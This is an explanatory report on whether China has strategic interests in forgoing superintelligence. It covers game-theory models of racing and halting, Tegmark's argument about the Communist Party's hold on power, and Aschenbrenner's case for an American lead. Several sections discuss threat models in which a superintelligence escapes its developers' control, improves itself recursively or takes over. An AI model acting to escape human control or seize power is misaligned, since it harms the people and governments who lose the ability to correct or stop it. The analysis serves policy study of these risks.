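# Whether China has strategic reasons to refrain from building superintelligence, and what that means for international AI agreements

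## Superintelligence, the two rivals and the basic strategic terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but companies in the United States and China have announced that they intend to. Many scientists and some politicians want governments to stop them. The usual objection is that if the United States stops, China will continue and win. This assumes that the Chinese government would be better off with superintelligence, and analysts disagree about whether it would. Some argue that China, and rival states generally, would gain if nobody built it. Others argue that racing is in each state's own interest, and still others doubt that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence.

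### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, a lower bar than superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar distinction and suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. A government could therefore want AGI in its factories, hospitals and armed forces and still prefer that nobody go further, and a treaty could in principle permit AGI while forbidding superintelligence.

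Whether AI development could stop between AGI and superintelligence depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term loosely, for any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. In that sense it has begun. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs its own successor without human help, which no laboratory has reported. If the improvements compounded fast enough, AI could pass from AGI to superintelligence in a short time, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The first state to reach superintelligence might then hold a decisive strategic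 advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate every rival. Rendall and colleagues take that prospect seriously but note that some disagree. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside effective human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. In earlier arms races, a weapon such as a missile threatened the country it was aimed at, but a superintelligence that escaped its developers would threaten their own country as much as its rival. Rendall and colleagues argue, in international relations terms, that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that an escaped superintelligence might itself end up at the top.

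The proposed remedy is a moratorium, a halt to superintelligence development that may be temporary (a pause) or lasting (a ban). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes both appeals and argues that such a halt can be in a state's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors list the institute as an affiliation.

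The question became pressing in 2026 because AI began to do a measurable share of the work of improving AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Its original chart showed that length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks earlier, followed an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.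 It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Both findings have gaps. Newsroom America reported that AI models had designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, so the models' judgment lags behind their coding. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment. Even so, by November people who had expected the worst dangers in perhaps a decade were talking about the next few years, according to Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

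### "Super intelligence" in American documents

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order keeps US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Film recommenders and route planners meet that definition, so the US government's two-word term covers AI of any kind and has no special connection with superintelligence.

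The statutory definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft legislative language for a new one, but only Congress can alter the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Usage is also inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces a supply-chain initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" further down. The article's own headline spells the government's term as one word, the usual spelling for the hypothetical technology. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has predicted that Congress will keep "SI" for the most advanced language models, those at or near the level of real superintelligence, which would add another meaning.

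This confusion over terms affects diplomacy. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported from the White House fact sheet that both leaders had agreed to use the term. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Asked about the difference, the ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to the Indian newspaper Mint, but it did not adopt that wording itself. The Chinese name better describes what the two governments agreed to do, which was to talk about the risks and benefits of AI. An agreement about "super intelligence" could cover chatbots, cyberattacks or military software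 without covering superintelligence.

### Who decides

In China the Communist Party leadership under Xi sets the direction of technology policy, and ministries turn it into plans, funding and rules. The National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry steer investment, the commerce ministry controls exports, and the foreign ministry handles negotiations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires security assessments and registration from companies that offer generative AI to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they do not apply to a dangerous model that is still inside the laboratory. Much of the official effort goes into diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy, rather than into advancing the most capable models.

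Companies develop the models. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud business, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are younger firms that specialise in AI. Their executives choose what to train and how to describe it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Because this is an executive's plan, it is weak evidence of what the Party leadership wants. But the Party has strong means of redirecting such a company, since it controls licences, much of the available capital and access to state projects, so the leadership's tolerance of the plan is some evidence of its views.

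Power is more scattered in the United States. The White House negotiates with foreign governments and has so far relied on voluntary arrangements with the companies. In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but asked developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* described this request as a break with his earlier hands-off approach. On the day of the renaming order, six companies signed further voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Congress could make such duties binding, and the Senate must approve any formal treaty by a two-thirds vote, though presidents often make lesser international commitments alone. The laboratories hold the expertise and decide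 what to build. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Arguments about racing and halting use terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing course alone. Some games have several equilibria. In an example from Roussel and colleagues, two friends prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than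 apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which they will pick.

Suppose China and the United States each choose whether to halt work on superintelligence or race to build it. In each cell, the left number is China's payoff and the right number is the United States' payoff. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Prisoner's dilemma | United States halts | United States races |
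|---|---|---|
| **China halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **China races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States halts, China gets 3 by halting and 4 by racing. If the United States races, China gets 1 by halting and 2 by racing. Racing is China's best response in either case, and the same holds for the United States. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although both would prefer to halt and get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

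In the first table, a state that races while its rival halts receives 4, the value of winning. If racing also brings a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the result, and that disaster would take away 20 points, the expected loss is a tenth of 20, or 2. The lone racer's payoff then drops from 4 to 2.

| Trust dilemma | United States halts | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
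| **China races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

China's best response is now to halt if the United States halts, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2, but still to race if the United States races, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both states halt and one in which both race. The mutual halt would be an equilibrium with any payoff below 3 for the lone racer.

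Strictly, a disaster would hurt both countries whoever caused it, so the loss of 2 belongs in every cell where either state races. Subtracting it from those cells leaves each side with 0 if both race, and a state that halts alone with −1. The best responses stay the same, because a state whose rival races is exposed to the danger whether or not it joins in. If joining the race added more than 1 point of expected loss, however, halting would become the best response whatever the rival did.

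In a trust dilemma, each side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to halt. Let *p* be that probability. With the numbers in the second table, halting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average, while racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does. Halting is therefore better only if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 2*p* on average, always one point more than halting, so racing is better however likely the rival is to halt.

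A mutual halt also requires the payoffs to change for both countries. If Chinese leaders feared loss of control and American leaders did not, the American payoff for racing alone would stay at 4. The United States would then race whatever China did, and China's best response would be to race too, however much it wanted a mutual halt.

Critics of a moratorium generally assume that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues note that other theorists have argued it is a trust dilemma. Both tables also treat the rivals as equals. A fuller model would give them different numbers, because the United States leads in AI capability (the "frontrunner") and China trails (the "laggard").

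### Interest, belief and commitment

A payoff can mean what an outcome is actually worth to a country or what its leaders believe it is worth, and Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the belief. Whether restraint would serve China is therefore a separate question from whether China's leaders think it would, and from whether they would sign an agreement and keep it. Writers often treat these three questions as one, although each requires different evidence.

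China's interests depend on how likely superintelligence is to escape control, how bad that would be and how much the winner of a race would gain. Official speeches can't settle those questions, though speeches, budgets and regulations are evidence of what China's leaders believe. When Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", they are judging its conduct and intentions, and they could be right even if racing would serve China's interests. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, separates intentions from interests less carefully. It cited Wu's roadmap at Alibaba as a reason to expect that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That argument treats a company's plan as a guide to what the state would do, and it applies to a halt by the United States alone, not to a halt by both countries.

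Commitment raises problems that neither interest nor belief can resolve. One is verification, which is how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Another is breakout, which means leaving an agreement or secretly breaking it to reach the banned capability first. Chinese leaders who preferred a world without superintelligence might still refuse to sign if they could not see inside American data centres. Leaders with little fear of losing control of superintelligence might sign anyway to hold back a rival that was ahead.

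## The case that China would gain by forgoing superintelligence

People who think China would be better off without superintelligence argue for this in two ways. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, bases his argument on the Communist Party's wish to stay in power. Other researchers base theirs on the dangers of an arms race, but they wrote mainly for American readers, so not all of their reasoning applies to Beijing. Neither Tegmark nor the other researchers want China to give up AI in general.

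### The Party's hold on power

Tegmark argues that the Chinese Communist Party's first aim is to keep power, so it will not tolerate anything in China that it cannot control. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the Party, and someone will probably be able to build one before anyone knows how to control it. If so, the Party has good reason to stop Chinese companies from building one. In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), Tegmark said Beijing would have this incentive even if the United States did not exist.

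Tegmark expects the United States and China each to restrain its own companies first, to protect itself, whereas most proposals for a moratorium treat restraint as a concession that each side makes in return for the other's. He thinks the two governments would then worry that North Korea or some other country might build superintelligence, and would press the rest of the world to join a moratorium.

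The argument depends mostly on the premise about control. Tegmark defends it in the essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024), arguing that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also distrusts any company that claims to have a secret plan for control, because a company that might lose the race would want its rivals to have such a plan and so would have no reason to hide one. In April 2026 he told a Capitol Hill panel that he had given up his own research into the inner workings of AI systems because the ability to build them was so far ahead of the understanding of how they work. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

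This is an informed judgement, but others in the field do not share it. Tegmark acknowledges that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other advocates of an American lead accept that people could lose control of AI but predict that they will not. Tegmark would also stop sooner than a ban on superintelligence requires. His 2024 essay is about AGI, which he thinks people would lose control of too. In this report's terms, he proposes a conditional pause, holding AGI back until its makers can give quantitative guarantees of safety, much as regulators hold back an untested drug.

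Tegmark argues that China would give up little by waiting. He distinguishes AGI from "tool AI", which is controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. He thinks tool AI could supply nearly all the benefits people hope for, and that both countries would gain far more from it than from dominating the other. That was easier to believe in 2024. By late 2026 the most valuable commercial systems were general-purpose agents that write software and do research, and it is hard to say whether these are tool AI or AGI. A Chinese government that wants AI throughout its economy would want those agents as well.

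The Party's record gives some support to the premise that it will not tolerate rival centres of power. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) gives the example of Jack Ma's financial technology company, Ant Group. When it grew too powerful, regulators stopped its stock market listing and forced it to restructure, and Ma largely vanished from public view. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the years from 2020 to late 2022 a "Crackdown Era" in which the Party reasserted control over technology companies. This seems to have done serious economic damage. The Diplomat links tighter regulation to a fall in the number of Chinese startups, from more than 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024, though the pandemic and a weak economy must also have played a part.

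But the crackdown ended, and the Carnegie Endowment treats it as one phase of a cycle that depends on economic growth and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. The Party was also able to deal with Ant even after the company had become powerful, because Ant still depended on licences, banks and courts. It would have no such opportunity with an escaped superintelligence, so it would have to forbid the technology in advance, while the technology still looked profitable and obedient. The Ant case does not show that the Party would do this.

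### Why control decides the argument

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, does not expect fear for Party rule to hold China back. She told CNBC that similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while building regulations that limit what AGI may do inside the country. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* similarly reports that the Party is struggling to reconcile Premier Li Qiang's call for "a relaxed environment" for the AI industry with safety measures that could slow progress. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that Beijing sees AI as crucial to its economic and military future but also fears that it could destabilise society.

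The internet is a good precedent only if superintelligence turns out to be controllable. The Party controlled the internet through the companies and cables that carried it, and nothing on the network was trying to escape. If superintelligence were equally controllable, Schaefer would be right, and the Party would have a strong reason to want it. Anthropic, which favours a firm American lead, warned in *2028* (2026) that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. The company has a commercial interest in that policy, but its reasoning is hard to fault. An obedient superintelligence would appeal to a ruling party worried about its survival more than any other technology, because it could read every message, anticipate every protest and follow orders without hesitation.

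Tegmark and Schaefer therefore agree about what the Party wants. The argument from Party control works only if China's leaders believe they could not control a superintelligence. It would lose force if they came to trust their engineers to do so, or if someone found a reliable method. At the 2026 panel, Tegmark said only that he suspected the Chinese government did not want to be overthrown, and that national security officials in both countries had not yet grasped the danger.

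### Musk's warning and the 2023 rules

An anecdote from Tegmark suggests that some Chinese officials have heard the argument and taken it seriously. He told CNBC that Elon Musk had described to him a high-level meeting with Chinese officials in early 2023. Musk had warned them that if China built AGI, a superintelligence would run the country in place of the Communist Party. According to Tegmark, the officials reacted strongly, some of them had never considered the possibility, and China introduced its first AI regulations less than a month later.

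*Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'* (Butts, 2023) reported that Musk himself gave a similar account of the warning during a live audio event on Twitter that July. He said he had told senior leaders, during a three-day visit to China at the end of May, that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Party's power, and he thought the point had "resonated". The Washington Times (2023) dated his meeting with the foreign minister to 30 May.

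By then the regulations were almost finished. The Cyberspace Administration of China had issued a draft on 11 April, according to DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), a Stanford University translation. Public consultation ended in May, according to Guarini Global's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The official notice accompanying the agency's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) dates their adoption to 23 May, a week before Musk met the foreign minister. The agency issued the final version on 10 July. China also had earlier rules on AI, dealing largely with deepfakes, which had taken effect about four months before the April draft, according to Hogan Lovells' *China’s proposals to regulate generative AI*.

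A warning at the end of May cannot have prompted a draft that came out in April. Tegmark said "early 2023", so he may have meant an earlier conversation, but Musk's own account seems to refer to the May visit. At most, that visit could have influenced the final wording or the timing of publication.

The content of the rules also fits the story badly. Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's final version requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to incite subversion of state power. It governs what chatbots tell the Chinese public. A government alarmed about a machine takeover would have regulated what laboratories may build, and these rules don't.

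Musk had reasons to describe Beijing as receptive. Anna Edgerton reported in the Deccan Herald that he admitted to "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a large factory. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who took part in the same event, asked whether China had ever played a constructive role in global institutions. Still, the anecdote shows that someone with access to senior officials put the Party-control argument to them directly and came away thinking they had understood it. The officials' own warnings about loss of control would be better evidence of what they believe.

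### "The Manhattan Trap"

According to the argument from Party control, superintelligence would be dangerous to its owner even without a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the AI research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford, considers the rivalry itself. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress on China proposed one in 2024, though for AGI rather than superintelligence.

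Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden jump in military capability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents, or a nuclear power could still threaten to retaliate. The second assumption is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid to race, because racing would then risk war and loss of control, and whoever held the finished system would be a danger.

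**Great-power war.** If the United States were close to superintelligence, China would risk losing its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and with it the mutual vulnerability that Chinese strategists rely on for stability. It would then have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. China might not need to attack if it could steal the technology, but then the American lead would disappear. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the racing state to avoid such an attack, none attractive. Its rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its construction sites, supply chains and electricity demand would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to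 win, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

A Chinese project that came close to superintelligence would endanger the American deterrent and give Washington the same motive to attack. China therefore risks war whichever country leads, and a halt by both would remove that risk.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons why the risk of an attack may be smaller than it sounds. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a determined programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless. But they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. On their account, an attack is unlikely early in a race and much more likely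 near the end, when it would also be hardest for either side to back down.

**Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's military could also overwhelm the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, loss of control becomes both more likely and more serious. To leave every rival behind, the system would have to improve extremely fast, and methods that controlled earlier versions might fail on later ones before anyone could replace them. Competition would also draw researchers away from safety. China would face these risks as much as the United States would.

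Katzke and Futerman first decline to take a position on how likely control is to fail, but later conclude that the probability is high. Their reasoning supports only the claim that control is more likely to fail if progress is sudden than if it is gradual. A Chinese leader could accept that, raise his own estimate of failure from 1% to 3%, and still think building superintelligence is worth the risk.

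*The Manhattan Trap* also concedes that a rational state may race despite a serious danger. In its example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally disastrous, they will build. Chinese leaders could make the same calculation with a higher chance that their rival builds it, because nothing yet stops American companies from trying. Restraint by China alone would make sense only if its leaders shared Tegmark's belief that any superintelligence would escape human control, whoever built it, so that a second project would bring no protection. The paper argues for a mutual halt, which it says both states would prefer to a race, as in a trust dilemma.

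**Concentrated power at home.** Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could endanger the state. The people who controlled it, whether in a company, a government project or a security service, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to stage a coup. Because a race requires speed and secrecy, few outsiders could stop them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory would probably destroy the liberal democracy its supporters wanted to protect.

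China has no liberal democracy to lose, so that conclusion does not apply to it, but the risk of a coup does. The Party has always insisted that it commands the army, and a superintelligence would be far more powerful than the army and controlled by a much smaller group. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a safe system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. The Chinese equivalent would be a system that obeys the Party even against the engineers and officers who run it. That is harder to build than a system that does what its operators tell it, and Party leaders would have to trust the builders that it worked.

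Superintelligence would probably affect members of China's leadership differently. A ruler in a one-party state depends on generals, police chiefs and provincial officials, which gives them some influence over him. If he personally commanded a superintelligence, he could manage without them. Most of the Party elite would lose by this, but the top leader might see it as the main attraction. He would need to be sure that the system obeyed only him, though a leader who has spent years removing rivals may well be confident of that. Because the top leader's view counts for most in China today, the danger of one person gaining this much power is a weaker reason for restraint in Beijing than in Washington.

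### Warnings to Washington that apply to Beijing

Rendall and colleagues, who direct their advice to the United States, also describe three risks of racing: the country could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. They state that China, too, has a vital interest in avoiding a race.

The risk of losing is greater for China because it starts from behind. Analysts dispute whether that is a reason to halt or to try harder, and the answer depends on what a trailing state can expect from a ban. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race will push China into joining one, but China could also provoke the United States. They note that the Trump administration already cites foreign competition as a reason not to regulate AI. An open Chinese drive for superintelligence would strengthen that case and speed up the American projects that Beijing has most reason to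 fear. China therefore gains something by not appearing to race, although it could get the same benefit by racing quietly.

Their paper also describes risks of war that do not depend on a deliberate attack to stop a rival's project. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could overestimate its own strength and enter a war expecting to win. A government might not know that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. A weaker nuclear state that was losing ground might let computers decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly did. China fits that description better than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also raise the stakes of a dispute over the island that could bring war to China's coast.

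These dangers are more plausible than a pre-emptive strike because they can arise even if nobody believes in superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would not remove them, since both countries could comply with it and still automate their armed forces with less capable AI. The ban would reduce the fear of a sudden and permanent defeat, but most of the other pressures would remain.

Loss of control is the risk that China and the United States share most completely, and Chinese leaders have no better information about it than anyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review that found nobody could be very confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human existence or that they pose none.

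Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, argued in Shanghai in July 2025 that this shared risk favours cooperation. He said that all countries want to prevent AI from taking over, and that any country that found a good method would gladly share it, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

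That precedent gives only limited support to the case for a halt, because the United States kept its bombs when it shared the technology for locking them. Safety research that made superintelligence easier to control would also make it safer to build, which would weaken the Party's strongest reason for forgoing it. Even if the Chinese government agreed with everything Hinton said in Shanghai, it could join the United States in that research and still let its companies continue developing superintelligence.

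## The case that China will race or break any agreement

Some people who expect China to race also think superintelligence is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it could lead to humanity's self-destruction. He concludes that the United States must stay well ahead, because a government that is afraid of losing will not slow down to make its systems safe. Much of the later American writing about an AI race with China repeats part of his argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

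### Lead first, negotiate later

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a small lead in superintelligence being militarily decisive. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He argues that nuclear weapons would not protect the country that fell behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

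In 2024 he thought China was behind but had a clear way to catch up. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He also thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms, or even a finished model.

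He expected China to start racing once the Party "wakes up to AGI", prompted by signs such as the automation of software engineering. He admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions, and that it might decide AI threatened its rule and stifle it with regulation, which is roughly what Tegmark predicts. But he "wouldn't count on it". He based this forecast on incentives. AI agents now write a great deal of software, so China's recent conduct is a fair test of it.

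Aschenbrenner calls the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect the other to be tempted too. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. If both had gone down to zero, the first to rebuild a few would have dominated the other. A ban on superintelligence resembles an agreement to go to zero, so successful arms treaties are a poor guide to whether it would last. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma in his view, and in a RAND model, because the gain from racing alone is so large.

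He therefore wants the United States to build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. Once American victory was certain, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted limits on who may build it. He models this on the bargain in which America helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb.

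The weak point in Aschenbrenner's plan is the American promise of non-interference. If superintelligence makes its owner as dominant as he says, China could not enforce that promise. Chinese leaders who accepted his premise would have strong reason to reject the deal and to sabotage the American project before it succeeded. He acknowledges this danger, writing that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous". His plan would be safest if China did not believe that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, but then China would also have much less reason to race.

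### The argument in Washington

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made racing to AGI the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), which asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. The government would give AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give the project national priority for supplies. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition is close to superintelligence, so the proposal was more ambitious than the term "AGI" suggests.

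In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) presented the commissioners' unanimous approval of the full report as a sign of bipartisan consensus on China. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) also found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. But agreement among Americans is not evidence of what China intends. The recommendation does not mention any Chinese AGI programme, and The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for a race "threadbare" on the day the report came out. Chinese officials could cite the recommendation as evidence of American intentions, and it would be stronger evidence than the Commission offered of China's intentions.

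The Future of Life Institute's call in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence drew similar replies, although some of its supporters had experience of great-power rivalry. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice among the signatories. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute replied that a moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. Pethokoukis (2026) made the general point again in May, in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, which asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI in late 2022. That would presumably have alarmed American officials, and Chinese officials faced the same situation when an American company released ChatGPT.

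Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro (2025) makes a broader case against a ban in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*. He argues that calls for a ban rest on speculation, that countries which restrict inquiry fall behind, and that governments should monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead. Like Pethokoukis, he mainly describes what the United States would lose by stopping alone. This objection applies to a halt by both countries only if China would refuse to join or would cheat. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin dismissed as "complete BS" the belief that China would carry on if America slowed down. A confident prediction either way is worth little without evidence from China.

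### AGI in Party and state documents

The most detailed evidence that Beijing is racing comes from Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that AGI was once an unstated aim of Chinese policy and is now an explicit one. He says Beijing wants both applications and frontier research, because applications bring growth and legitimacy while frontier research gives China general AI that foreigners can't withhold. He therefore rejects the common view that China cares about applications and America about the frontier.

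He traces the aim to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which lists "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research subjects. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global competition and called for "disruptive" breakthroughs. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city adopted measures in 2023 to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025. That month Xi urged the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI and "win the advantage". In August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

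Much of this depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI", a description that fits any modern chatbot. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, examined the ambiguity in April 2025 in a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Politburo first used the term in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained it by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and said the general kind was still in its early stages. The industry ministry then used the term in a funding round that also covered the metaverse. The AGI projects it offered to fund aimed to build data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

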